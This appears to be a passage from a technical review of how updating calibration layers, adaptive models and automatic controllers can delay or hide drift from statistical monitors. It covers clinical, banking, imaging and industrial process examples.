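Whether drift is masked depends more on ADWIN's input than on how it sets its window. ADWIN can detect the drift in the worked example from the squared errors of the corrected scores, even after a complete correction, because refinement has worsened. If its input is the unsquared difference between outcome and forecast, it misses the drift even in the raw scores, as the observed-to-expected ratio did.

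Dynamic calibration curves relate predicted risks to observed frequencies, and the software adjusts them slightly after every outcome. For each new patient, it records the distance between the prediction and the curve, and an adaptive window signals when that distance grows. The window also indicates which recent patients to use for an update. The curve resembles an updating layer, but it only measures calibration error and doesn't change the predictions. If an updating layer follows the same outcomes at about the same speed, the curve for the corrected predictions stays close to the diagonal and the recorded distances stay small.

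Some clinical designs combine monitoring and updating in a single loop. Levy and colleagues' survival calculator repeated its check after every 500 patients. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes a similar loop for surgical risk models, which researchers trained on operations from 2013 and then monitored and updated through 2023. In both cases, each correction changes the predictions that the next check examines.

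### Restarting after every correction

Restarting the detector after a correction discards evidence about forecasts the system no longer makes, but frequent restarts can let slow drift pass without a signal.

Suppose the event rates in the worked example move from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% in thirty steps of one percentage point, with 100 cases at each step. After each step, the layer adjusts to the new rates and the chart, now testing for a slope of 0.5, resets to zero. The corrected scores are off by only one percentage point at each step, so the chart's statistic falls by between 0.004 and 0.06 per case on average. An alarm at each step again depends on chance, even though the AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.60 over the thirty steps.

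As in the ward with 11 alerts a day, each step is smaller than the change the chart was set to detect, and restarting the chart prevents the steps from adding up. A chart on the raw scores, with the same test and no restarts, begins to rise once the higher group's event rate falls below about 83%, and on average it would pass a limit of 5 by the time that rate reaches 80%. These figures follow from the chart's arithmetic. A more sensitive chart on the corrected scores could detect smaller steps, but it would need more cases for each one, and the next correction may come before it has enough. In the retraining simulations of Feng and colleagues, the chart also often missed small shifts.

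*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* describes a test that has a related problem even without a layer. The test sorts patients into ten risk groups and updates one group with each new outcome. In simulations, it detected a model with a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. The test uses all outcomes since deployment, so it measures calibration over that whole period. To track drift, the monitor has to start a new test each month or quarter, using only that period's outcomes. If the layer is refitted on the same schedule, each test covers only the drift since the last refit.

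A restart also requires a new reference period, and drift may already be under way during it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an extreme example from long conversations with language models, where performance declined from the first turn, even in the conversations meant to define normal behaviour. With limits set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the best detector in one of its studies found only 6.7% of the changes, hardly more than chance. Elsewhere in the paper, setup took so many turns that a monitor could not signal before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. A detector that loses its first 40 observations after each restart would never signal if corrections restarted it every 40 observations.

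Franck and colleagues recommend investigating a signal before recalibrating, to find out whether someone has changed the model, the conditions are new, or unfamiliar objects have appeared.

Another option is to let the model change but keep the reference fixed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies this to models that keep adjusting their own parameters in use. If outcomes are available, the monitor averages the loss of all model versions since deployment. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of this average exceeds a cautious upper estimate of the original model's loss on its original data, plus a tolerance chosen in advance. The lower estimate holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays limited. Because updates do not change the reference, a series of small losses adds up.

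If this monitor were applied by analogy to a calibration layer and tracked the Brier score, it would detect the drift in the worked example, because the score rises from 0.09 to 0.24 even after full correction. But it would react slowly, because it averages over every case since the first day. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a sudden drift after 10,000 good cases, the average would need another 5,000 cases just to reach the alarm level.

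### Tolerating mild shifts

A tolerance in the loss lets small losses pass, whatever their cause. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to separate changes in the mix of cases from changes in the outcomes of similar cases. Its method also bets on ranks. It gives each new case a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error, and compares that score with those of a reference set. If 5% of the reference cases are at least as strange, the rank is 0.05, and a bet on low ranks multiplies the money by 1.45.

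An ordinary monitor of this type also raises an alarm when the inputs change harmlessly. WATCH therefore runs a second betting game that uses only the inputs. When that game detects a shift, WATCH starts giving more weight to reference cases that resemble the new ones. For example, if a hospital begins to treat younger patients, WATCH compares the model's errors on them mainly with its errors on young patients in the reference set. An alarm then means either that the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to work or that similar patients now have different outcomes. The second explanation is more likely if the game on the inputs has detected no shift.

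Prinster and colleagues tested this on images with artificial changes in brightness.

| Test images | Ordinary monitor | WATCH |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | No alarm | No alarm |
| Mildest change, more than half still clean | Alarm | No alarm |
| Medium change, 40% still clean | Not reported | Reacts, but no alarm |
| Strongest change, 30% still clean | Not reported | Alarm |

In a separate test on medical spending data, the mix of people changed but the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The ordinary monitor raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH detected it about as quickly as the ordinary monitor. On three datasets, WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 cases on average, while a method that tracked the loss directly needed 537, 603 and 803.

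The false-alarm guarantee requires that new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones, but early versions of the paper left out this assumption. Prinster and colleagues corrected the omission after finding a counterexample with three observations. The assumption holds automatically in the setting they tested, so the experimental results remain valid.

WATCH adapts through weights that depend only on the inputs, and its reference set stays fixed once the reweighting starts. If similar patients begin to have different outcomes than before, the weights cannot absorb the change. An updating calibration layer can, because it learns from outcomes, and this is the kind of change for which WATCH is meant to raise an alarm. WATCH's guarantee also assumes that the model was trained beforehand on separate data. The raw output of a locked base model meets that condition, but the output of a layer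 that keeps updating does not.

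## Monitors that have no outcome labels

A bank that lends to 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% expects five defaults. It can check this only after a year, because a default usually means three missed payments within twelve months. Banks therefore look for earlier signs of trouble in the applications and the scores, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). For some other models, the outcomes never arrive, and in medical imaging the obstacle is often the cost of labeling images by hand. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues note in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (2025) that hospitals typically have no reliable labels for the images a classifier processes in use.

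Unlabelled data can't reveal a model's accuracy without further assumptions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this holds even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data can be determined only if an assumption about the shift also determines how the new outcomes relate to the inputs.

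In an invented example, half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. A model that repeats the test result is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of positive tests falls from 60% to 42%. If patients with the same result still have the same risk (covariate shift), the model's accuracy is now 82%. If the disease has become rarer but the test is still positive for the same shares of sick and healthy patients (label shift), accuracy is 74%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a monitor can't distinguish them without outcome labels.

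### Tests on the inputs

An input-drift test compares recent inputs with those from a reference period. It uses the data that goes into the base model, so a calibration layer cannot affect it. But it misses any concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the worked example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the event rates move to 60% and 40% while the inputs stay the same, so even a perfect input test cannot detect the fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6.

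Input tests can also raise alarms over harmless changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues calculate that if the share of men among 100,000 bank customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a *p*-value of 0.15%. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that detecting a shift does not adequately measure its effect on the model.

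### Tests on the distribution of scores

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares how cases are spread over a set of groups now and in a reference period:

PSI = Σ (share now − reference share) × ln(share now ÷ reference share)

By a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues report that critics object to these limits because they don't depend on the number of cases or groups. The index is also infinite if a group is empty in one period but not the other.

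The groups can be levels of an input, such as income, or bands of predicted default risk. With risk bands, refitting the calibration layer can change the index even if the customers stay the same. The table shows an invented bank with three risk bands. In the first scenario, every customer's odds of default double. In the second, a new data supplier causes the base model to double its estimate of every customer's odds, although nobody's true risk has changed.

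| | Below 2% | 2–5% | Above 5% | PSI of corrected scores | PSI of raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | – |
| True odds double, layer left alone | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| True odds double, layer refitted | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Raw odds double, layer left alone | 25% | 30% | 45% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Raw odds double, layer refitted | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 0.38 |

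In the first scenario, refitting the layer makes a previously hidden change visible in the score distribution. In the second, refitting hides a fault in the base model's data, though it makes the corrected risks accurate again. The PSI of the raw scores has the same meaning in both scenarios because it depends only on the inputs and the base model. The PSI of the corrected scores also depends on the layer, so it is hard to interpret without a record of when the layer changed.

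The average score is an even weaker check. du Pisanie and colleagues point out that drift in one input, which raises predicted risks, can offset drift in another, which lowers them. An analyst who looks only at the average would wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

### Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

Other monitors try to estimate accuracy directly. The simplest method averages the model's confidence in its own predictions:

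estimated accuracy = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₙ*) ÷ *n*

Here *sᵢ* is the probability the model gives its chosen answer. In the worked example, a score of 0.1 means the model predicts "no event" with a confidence of 0.9, so the average confidence before the drift is 0.9.

In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove that a model's average confidence is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy if confidence is calibrated on the current data. Calibration means that a share *s* of the predictions with confidence *s* are right, so the expected accuracy over all predictions equals the average confidence. The variance of the estimate is at most 1/(4*n*) for *n* predictions, so it becomes more precise as predictions accumulate.

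If the predictions are also independent, their confidences determine how much the number of correct answers should vary. For 500 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, the 95% interval for accuracy is roughly 87% to 93%. This interval accounts for chance variation but not for miscalibration. After the drift in the worked example, a monitor with a fixed calibration layer would still report 90% with the same interval, although the true accuracy is 60%.

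To test the method, Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven types of classifier on simulated data with two inputs. They fitted isotonic regression once, on data like the training data, to correct the classifiers' scores. They then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% while keeping the relation between inputs and outcomes the same. They estimated accuracy on batches of 500 cases, 1,000 times for each model and level of shift. When the best boundary between the two classes was a straight line, estimates from raw scores were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, and those from corrected scores by 1.3. With a curved boundary, the errors were 6.1 and 4.2 points.

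The error of the corrected estimates correlated almost perfectly with the calibration error (0.98 and 0.99). The worst case was logistic regression with the curved boundary, which a straight line cannot fit.

| Share of hard cases | Accuracy of logistic regression | Calibration error of corrected scores | Average error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.1% | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |
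| 40% | 65.8% | 13.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 50% | 59.4% | 20.1 points | 19.8 points |
| 60% | 51.8% | 27.2 points | 26.8 points |

At every stage, the model's accuracy equalled the share of cases without the outcome, the same accuracy as answering "no" every time. That answer was right for 80% of the original cases, and the fixed layer's confidence stayed at about 80% as the outcome became more common. So the estimate can fail even under pure covariate shift, if cases with the same score have different risks and their mix changes. XGBoost, a more flexible model, fell from 92% to 87% accuracy on the same data, and its estimates stayed within about one point of its actual accuracy on average.

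Garg and colleagues propose a related method that counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidence scores. It sets a confidence threshold on old labelled data so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate, then uses the share of new cases below the threshold to estimate the new error rate. On image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, it did worse overall than average confidence. The threshold applies only to the calibration layer it was set on, so refitting the layer requires a new threshold.

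A calibration layer can get the average confidence right while leaving confidence too high for some classes and too low for others. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) explains that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The paper's tool, MOVAL, fits separate corrections for each class and combines several measures of confidence. In three image classification tasks, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its estimates of precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, were still off by 24 points.

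MOVAL also applies the correction it fitted on old data to new data without adjusting it. Li and colleagues call this "an assumption, not a guarantee". For severe shifts, they recommend labelling a small sample of new images to check the correction and refit it if necessary.

### How recalibration can reveal drift

Refitting the layer on recent outcomes can make average confidence a sign of drift. In the worked example, the refit changes scores of 0.9 to 0.6 and scores of 0.1 to 0.4. Every prediction then has a confidence of 0.6, so the model's average confidence equals its true accuracy. The refit brings the ECE back to zero and also makes the loss of accuracy visible in the scores.

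| Monitor in the worked example | Before drift | After drift, layer left alone | After drift, layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-drift test | No signal | No signal | No signal |
| PSI of corrected scores, ten bands of equal width | 0 | 0 | Infinite, since the old bands are empty |
| Average confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| True accuracy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If corrected scores match current frequencies exactly, their distribution alone determines the AUC (here 0.60) and the Brier score (here 0.24), as well as accuracy. NannyML, an open-source monitoring library, uses calibrated scores in this way to estimate several performance measures without labels. An updating layer can therefore hide drift from a monitor that compares scores with outcomes, while helping a monitor that has only the scores to estimate performance.

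But the layer needs recent labels to do this, and older cases in its fitting data slow its response. At a bank that waits a year for outcomes, average confidence would stay at 0.9 for the first year after a sudden drift.

Some methods refit the calibration layer without new labels. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, and *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) calls this the mainstream approach to calibration under covariate shift. But weighting cannot correct for concept shift. In the worked example, the inputs are the same as before, so every old case keeps its weight. The refitted layer still turns 0.9 into 0.9, and the drift stays hidden.

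Anyone with enough recent labels to refit the layer could also use them to measure accuracy directly. A random sample of 100 labelled cases would be plenty to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%. Average confidence is more useful for the many unlabelled cases that follow, as long as the new calibration lasts. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines labelled and unlabelled data more systematically, estimating accuracy, AUC and ECE from 20 to 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

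### Replacing the reference set

All these monitors compare current data with a reference, and replacing that reference can hide drift too. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner et al., 2024) describes such a case with MMC+, a drift metric for medical images. The study applied MMC+ to a model that checks chest X-rays for nine findings, using 90,581 examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital.

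MMC+ compares the last 30 days with a reference period, here October to December 2019. It measures changes in the images' appearance, in their metadata (such as the position of the patient) and in the model's raw outputs. From each of these three measurements, it subtracts the average distance between windows within the reference period, then divides by the standard deviation of those distances and averages the three results. The alarm limit is 10, because no distribution has more than about 1% of its values ten or more standard deviations above its mean.

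The metric passed the limit about four weeks after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 on 10 March 2020, and stayed above it. If the drift began on that day, MMC+ raised no false alarms and missed 27 of 479 windows. Such a delay is expected with a 30-day window, which at first contains mostly older images.

An alarm did not always mean worse performance. The AUC for lung opacity improved during the pandemic, while the AUC for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) dropped and stayed low. The metadata showed that, when the cardiomegaly AUC dropped, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40%. The heart looks larger in such images, which probably explains the drop. The scores alone would not have been enough to find this explanation.

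Merkow and colleagues then replaced the reference period with October to December 2020, and MMC+ returned to its normal range. They intend this as the last step, after an audit and any repairs needed to restore acceptable performance. In their data, however, the AUC for cardiomegaly stayed low until the test period ended in mid-2021. The new reference period therefore made poor performance the baseline for that finding, and a hospital relying on MMC+ alone would have had no further warning.

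Keeping the old reference forever is also a problem, because a metric that has been above its limit since early April 2020 cannot raise a new alarm when something else goes wrong. If a hospital buys a new scanner and a labelled sample shows that the model works as well on the new images as on the old ones, replacing the reference is sensible. The original reference was useful because the model's performance on it was known, and a new one needs the same evidence. A metric that has levelled off does not provide that evidence, because a model can be consistently bad.

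The performance standard should therefore stay fixed when the reference changes. For the X-ray model, that means comparing each finding's AUC in late 2020 with its AUC in late 2019. If eight findings pass but cardiomegaly fails, the hospital could repair or switch off the cardiomegaly part of the model before accepting the new reference.

The same applies to average confidence. In the worked example, refitting the layer lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6, which reveals the drift. But the monitoring team hides the drift again if it then adopts 0.6 as the new baseline.

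## How automatic correction delays detection

Many factories use two kinds of quality control at once. An automatic controller keeps adjusting the process to hold its output on target, and a control chart is supposed to show when something has gone wrong. But a good controller removes the errors that would reveal a fault on the chart. Engineers have studied this conflict since the late 1980s. J. F. MacGregor was apparently the first to propose charts for automatically controlled processes, in 1988, according to *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (Vander Wiel, Tucker et al., 1992).

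### The window of opportunity

Integral control is one of the most popular methods. The controller adds up all the errors so far and makes a correction proportional to the total. Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, writes it as

*xₜ* = *k*(*e*₀ + *e*₁ + … + *eₜ*)

Here *eₜ* is the output's deviation from target at time *t*, *xₜ* is the correction (the control action), and *k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. Each new error changes the correction by *k* × *eₜ*. After a sudden, lasting shift in the process (a step change), a stable controller settles at a new constant correction. The correction can stay constant only if the errors average zero, because a nonzero average would keep changing it. The average output error therefore returns to zero even though the cause of the shift remains.

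Suppose a worn seal cools an oven by 10 degrees, and after each reading the controller corrects 40% of the remaining error. The errors start at 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 and 1.3 degrees, and their sum never exceeds 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25 degrees. A CUSUM chart with a reference value of 2 rises by 8, 4, 1.6 and 0.2, to about 13.8, and then falls. If its limit is 15, it will signal only if noise pushes it over. Without the controller, the chart would rise by 8 at every reading and signal at the second one.

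Tsung calls the short period when the output still shows the shift a "window of opportunity". After that, the controller keeps the oven at the right temperature by supplying 10 degrees of extra heat for as long as the seal stays worn.

### A calibration layer as a controller

An updating layer can work in the same way. The simplest kind adjusts only its intercept *b*, by a fixed step size *η*, after every outcome:

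new *b* = old *b* + *η*(*y* − *q*)

Here *y* is the outcome and *q* the corrected probability. The intercept is a running total of past errors, like the correction in the oven. If an outbreak doubles every patient's odds, the intercept has to rise by ln 2, or 0.69. With a step size of 0.05, this takes 0.69 ÷ 0.05, or about 14, more events than the corrected probabilities predicted. Apart from chance, this surplus is the only evidence of the outbreak available to a monitor that compares observed and expected events. A larger hospital accumulates the same surplus sooner. Doubling the step size halves the surplus to 7.

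In this comparison, the corrected probability is the controlled output, and the layer's slope and intercept are the control action. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a controller that adds heat makes the oven hotter, but a calibration layer changes only the reported probability and cannot restore the model's ranking of cases once it has deteriorated. A monitor can measure this deterioration, which the correction cannot reset, whereas an oven's temperature has no equivalent measure.

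### Charting the output or the control action

Since the correction lasts as long as the fault, an obvious remedy is to chart the correction. Tsung compared the two options in simulations of four processes with different disturbances. The disturbance *dₜ* followed

*dₜ* = *φdₜ*₋₁ + *aₜ* − *θaₜ*₋₁

where *aₜ* is a random shock, *φ* sets how much of one disturbance carries over to the next, and *θ* how much of the previous shock it subtracts. The simulated controller did not use integral control. It used minimum-mean-squared-error control, which cancels the predictable part of each disturbance and can leave part of a lasting shift in the output. Tsung then shifted each process by two standard deviations, 10,000 times. The charts were of the simplest type, which signals when a single value falls outside fixed limits, and gave about one false alarm per 370 observations.

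| *φ*, *θ* | Average observations to a signal, chart on the control action | Chart on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5 | 7.6 | 40.9 |
| 0.8, −0.5 | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| −0.8, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.8, −0.5 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

Tsung's formulas explain the first and last rows. In the first process, the output settles 0.9 standard deviations from target and the control action settles 2.7 from normal, each measured in its own standard deviations. In the last process, these two distances are reversed. Its disturbances tend to alternate between high and low, so after a high value the controller corrects for a low one. After a lasting shift, this correction goes the wrong way and leaves the output 20% further from target than it would be without control.

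Few engineers know their process well enough to tell which chart will work better, so Tsung recommends watching both series. Using two charts can double the rate of false alarms, to one in about 185 observations, unless the limits on both are widened. Another solution is to combine the two values into a single statistic, Hotelling's *T*², which measures how unusual the pair is. In earlier work, Tsung and others favoured two charts when the output and the control action were weakly correlated and the single statistic when they were strongly correlated.

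A layer that fully corrects a lasting drift resembles the first process, because calibration returns to normal while the layer's slope or intercept stays away from its launch value. To detect the drift, a monitor has to compare the slope with that launch value. Tsung shows that subtracting the predictable part from the control action leaves only a multiple of the output error. Under integral control, for instance, the latest change in the correction is exactly *k* × *eₜ*. By the same logic, a team that checks only how far the slope has moved since the last refit is in effect still monitoring the errors of the corrected output.

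### Control and charts in a polymer plant

Vander Wiel and colleagues combined control and charts at a General Electric plant that made polymer resin in five reactors. The target viscosity for each batch was 100 on a coded scale, and the plant adjusted viscosity by adding more or less than the usual 50 gallons of catalyst. The new controller set the difference from 50 gallons at 0.8 times the previous difference minus 0.4 times the previous viscosity error. If the last batch had received 51 gallons and come out at 103, the next would receive 49.6 gallons.

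| Typical viscosity error (root mean square) | Estimated without any adjustment | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1988, operators adjusted the catalyst | 6.00 | 4.15 |
| 1989, the controller adjusted the catalyst | 8.62 | 3.48 |

The product became more consistent even though the process became less consistent, so anyone who looked only at the viscosity would have concluded that the process had improved. The estimates in the middle column assume that each gallon of catalyst raises viscosity by 1.5 units, so they are less certain than the actual errors.

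Vander Wiel and colleagues left integral action out of their controller because they wanted to find and remove the causes of lasting shifts. The controller leaves about a quarter of such a shift in the output, where a CUSUM chart can detect it. Even so, the correction made the chart much less sensitive. For one group of reactors, they designed the chart to quickly detect a shift of 2.8 units in the output, but it took a shift of 10.9 units in the underlying process to produce one that large.

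The staff traced the chart's signals to a faulty valve that left catalyst in the feed line. Most of the signals also coincided with thermal events, and an engineering study confirmed that poor heat transfer sometimes limited the reactions. The plant reprogrammed its temperature control and began to rebuild its heat-exchange system. The standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35%, partly because of other engineering work at the time.

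Vander Wiel and colleagues also point out that anyone who knows the control rule can reconstruct the viscosity record from the catalyst record, or vice versa, so both contain the same information. This is consistent with Tsung's results because a simple chart tests each value separately, so its results still depend on which record is charted. For a calibration layer, the control rule corresponds to a log of every version of the layer. If the layer is strictly increasing, a monitor with that log can recover the raw scores from the corrected ones.

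### A race between retraining and monitoring

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, by Feng and colleagues, provides the most direct measurements of this delay for clinical risk models. Their score-based CUSUM chart subtracts the risk expected from earlier patients' data from each patient's outcome, then multiplies the difference by the model's prediction and by a constant. These products average zero as long as the predictions keep the same relation to the outcomes. The chart adds them up from every possible starting point, takes the largest total, and signals when that total exceeds a limit set by simulation. Users don't have to specify in advance which change to look for.

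Online Platt scaling updates its slope and intercept with almost the same products that the chart uses. Once the calibration layer has learned to remove an error, the chart can therefore no longer add it up.

Feng and colleagues found a median delay of 80 observations in a simulation where a logistic regression predicted an outcome from eight variables, whose true effects shrank by 80% at observation 50. The model was retrained with an exponentially weighted average forecaster, which gives more weight to candidate models with smaller past losses. The chart usually raised an alarm because it could detect such a large shift within a few observations, while retraining took many more to correct it. With a 50% shift, retraining often corrected the model before the chart detected the change, and fewer than half of the runs produced an alarm.

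The simulation retrained the whole model and did not include a calibration layer, but a logistic layer could have made the same correction. The drift shrank every effect in the same proportion, which left the patients' order of risk unchanged. A model that had learned the original effects would therefore need only a new slope of 0.2 after the large shift or 0.5 after the small one. For this reason, these results are probably a better guide to calibration layers than most retraining experiments are.

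Retraining also could not restore the lost discrimination. The best possible AUC, roughly calculated from the simulated effects, was about 0.82 before the drift, 0.70 after the small shift and 0.58 after the large one. More than half of the runs with the small shift ended without an alarm, even though discrimination had become much worse. The chart tested only calibration, so it was not designed to detect this loss.

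A calibration layer can also cause alarms. In a simulation without drift, Feng and colleagues retrained two types of model on all earlier patients and set the chart's false-alarm rate at 10%. A logistic regression set off alarms in about 10% of runs when the chart measured shifts in probability, and in 16% when it measured them in log-odds. They also tested gradient boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are often poorly calibrated, and applied Platt scaling to every new version. The alarm rates on the same two measures were 19% and 24%. Platt scaling improved calibration but did not keep it perfect at all times, so the additional alarms reflected real calibration errors, even though the patients had not drifted.

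### Patients missing from the record

Feng and colleagues also had to keep the outcomes used for retraining separate from those used for monitoring. If an outcome is used to update the model and also enters the monitoring chart, it can create a false connection between predictions and outcomes. Splitting the outcomes slows both retraining and monitoring. In their hospital data, 60% of patients went to monitoring and 40% to retraining, so it took about 167 patients to provide 100 for the chart.

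The chart uses only patients who received standard care, so it also loses patients whom doctors treat because they trust the model. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the predictions, doctors who treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, and doctors who treated nearly everyone above 50% risk and almost nobody below. When risk shifted at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference to the delay. When the shift was largest among high-risk patients, more trust delayed the alarm substantially, because doctors were treating the patients whose outcomes would have revealed the shift. Feng and colleagues suggest warning doctors against relying too much on the model or, where ethical, randomly withholding its recommendations for some patients.

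A change in doctors' behaviour can also hide drift. In another simulation, doctors began to act on a factor missing from the records just as the drift began, in a way that made the drift look smaller. The chart's chance of detecting the drift fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this worst case unlikely, since the doctors would have to know exactly when performance had declined.

In the replay of surgical records, only the locked version of the nausea model set off an alarm. The model was a random forest trained on operations from January 2018 to May 2019, with inputs such as age, sex, smoking and blood tests. Possible causes of the alarm included new rules for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic, and the health effects of COVID-19.

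But the replay used a false-alarm rate of 20%, so the locked model could have raised an alarm even without any change. The two versions also had different monitoring and reference periods. The simulations varied one factor at a time, so they are more convincing evidence of the delay.

### Models that adapt while in use

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test of a correction layer. The researchers left three large forecasting models unchanged and corrected the models' forecasts with a slope and intercept that were updated over time. The forecasts covered the next 96 steps of five public data series, including electricity use and road traffic. After a lasting change, the layer corrected for the error within 96 steps, and the monitor on the corrected forecasts lost the signal. The unchanged models' errors stayed high, so a monitor on those errors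 could still have detected the change later. The forecasts were of quantities, not probabilities, but the arrangement is the same as with a Platt layer on a locked base model.

The same monitor also raised alarms when nothing was wrong. It bet on the ranks of the errors, a method that limits false alarms only if the errors are equally likely to occur in any order. But consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of the values they predict, so one surprise affects many errors in a row. In a simulation with no change, this overlap alone increased the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th forecast restored the limit on false alarms when the correction was fixed at its true value. When the layer was still learning, this reduced alarms, but Han and colleagues could not prove a limit.

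With realistic delays in feedback, the corrected forecasts were worse than the original ones in 29 of 30 comparisons. A calibration layer can therefore hide a change from its own monitor without improving the forecasts.

A large drift can be harder to detect than a moderate one if the model adapts faster to it. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Blind Spot Paradox* with an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that learn from every case and replace trees that no longer fit. A CUSUM chart outside the forest added up its classification errors. With an alarm limit of 25, the chart missed 8% of drifts that initially raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that initially raised it by 50 points. With a limit of 50, the chart detected none of 100 drifts that raised the error rate by 33 points. When the researchers prevented the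 forest from replacing trees, the chart detected 49.

They also derived a condition for missing the drift. If errors are elevated for *W* cases, the chart stays below its limit during that time with a probability of at least 1 − *ε* when

limit ≥ *s* + *μW* + √((*W* ÷ 2) × ln(*W* ÷ *ε*))

Here *s* is the chart's value when the drift begins and *μ* is its average gain per case. If the chart starts at zero and gains an average of 0.32 per case for 50 cases, the average total is 16, and the square root adds a margin of about 13 for chance. A chart with a limit of 30 would miss the drift at least 95% of the time. A lower limit helps, but Minato and colleagues found that with a limit of 8, even a little noise in the outcomes caused too many false alarms.

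ADWIN, which compares older and newer data instead of adding up errors, did better when it checked as often as the forest did. When both checked after every case, ADWIN missed fewer than 5% of drifts above 30 points. With the software's default of one check every 32 cases, it missed more than half of drifts above 35 points, because the forest had often adapted between checks.

These blind spots depend on the forest relearning the task and making fewer mistakes, which an ordinary calibration layer can't do. In the worked example with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and stays there after the layer has adjusted, so a chart of classification errors would keep accumulating evidence of drift. A chart of calibration errors would have the blind spot, because those errors disappear once the layer adjusts.

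The method used to update a model also affects how quickly a monitor detects the next change. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) compared methods for updating a model of a 3D-printing process, with the drift detector recalibrated after each update. At the next change, the detector raised alarms much later for versions that retrained only the network's final part than for versions that made small adjustments throughout the network. Of the two methods, retraining the final part is more like refitting a calibration layer, but the detector used the network's gradients, so the result may not apply to a monitor that uses only probabilities.

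### When the true outcomes never arrive

Some models adapt without being given the right answers. TENT, for example, adjusts an image classifier to make its predictions on new images more confident. Because such a model's errors are unknown, Schirmer and colleagues changed their risk monitor to use the model's uncertainty instead. TENT reduces uncertainty whether or not the predictions are right, so they set a new uncertainty threshold for each version of the model, using 1,000 old labelled images.

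As the images gradually became noisier, TENT postponed the point at which the model's average error exceeded the tolerated level. The monitor also raised its alarm later, but this was not masking, because the model made fewer mistakes in the meantime. The monitor also detected a deliberately provoked collapse, in which the model put every image in the same class. It failed under severe shifts with methods that adapt only the last layer, because these made the model's uncertainty too similar across images. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest typical example of a class worked better than measuring uncertainty.

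*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that collapse is hard to recognise without labels, because when a model predicts only a few classes, it may have collapsed or the new images may really belong to only a few classes. The paper's method resets the model when its predictions become too one-sided. Even unnecessary resets often improved performance, so false alarms did little harm. They would do much more harm if each one took a medical model out of service.

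### Hidden faults or successful maintenance

MacGregor wrote in 1988 that automatic controllers "might be thought of as bandaids that hide things that should be improved". Tsung likewise warns that hidden faults may eventually cause catastrophic failures. Feng and colleagues see the delay in detection more favourably, arguing that a fast and adaptive updating method can considerably extend a model's useful life. If the updated model is as well calibrated as before, a calibration monitor should not raise an alarm.

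The disagreement is partly about what the monitor is for. A monitor that checks whether current predictions are safe to use should not raise an alarm after a successful repair, but one meant to detect changes in the world, or faults that someone could fix, still should. Minato and colleagues count a drift as missed even if the forest has already recovered its accuracy, which makes sense only for the second purpose. Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to adapt to mild input shifts without raising an alarm, which suits the first.

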